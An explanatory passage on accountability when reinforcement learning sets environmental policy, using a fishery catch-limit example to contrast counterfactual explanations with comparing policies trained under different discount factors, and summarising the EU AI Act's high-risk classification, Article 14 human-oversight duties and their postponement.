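In environmental policy, the people who run a system are often not the people affected by its decisions. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) examines how using reinforcement learning in this field affects existing power relations and who remains accountable, with fisheries and climate measures as examples. It describes reinforcement learning as possibly the most promising kind of machine learning for environmental problems and the one with the most pressing dangers.

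Suppose a learned policy sets a fishery's yearly catch limit. A counterfactual explanation might show the managing agency that the limit would have been 10% higher if the last survey had counted more fish. The fishers can't change the survey, and they may object to something the explanation leaves out, such as the discount factor. It determines how the policy balances present catches against future ones, but a developer may see it as just another training setting.

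Comparing the catch limits of policies trained with different discount factors would reveal this choice, which a counterfactual state can't do. Somebody has to pay for the extra policies and let outsiders request the comparison. If only the vendor can run the program, the vendor also decides which alternatives the public sees. An agency could avoid this by reserving the right to query the policy and by publishing the reward along with the catch limit.

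The law requires human oversight of AI in some infrastructure. Artelt and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act classifies AI in critical infrastructure, including water networks, as high-risk. The Act's wording is narrower and covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other uses, so whether a controller qualifies depends on its role in the plant. Zech and colleagues describe AI in buildings as low-risk under the Act, but add that certain building systems must meet requirements for transparency, logging and human oversight.

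Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The Act doesn't require counterfactual explanations. They could help operators interpret an output, but an explanation that makes operators accept more of the policy's mistakes would undermine the oversight the article requires.

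These high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists itself, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. A utility that orders a controller now will probably still be running it in December 2027, so the contract should guarantee access to the policy, a log of its decisions and a way to override it.
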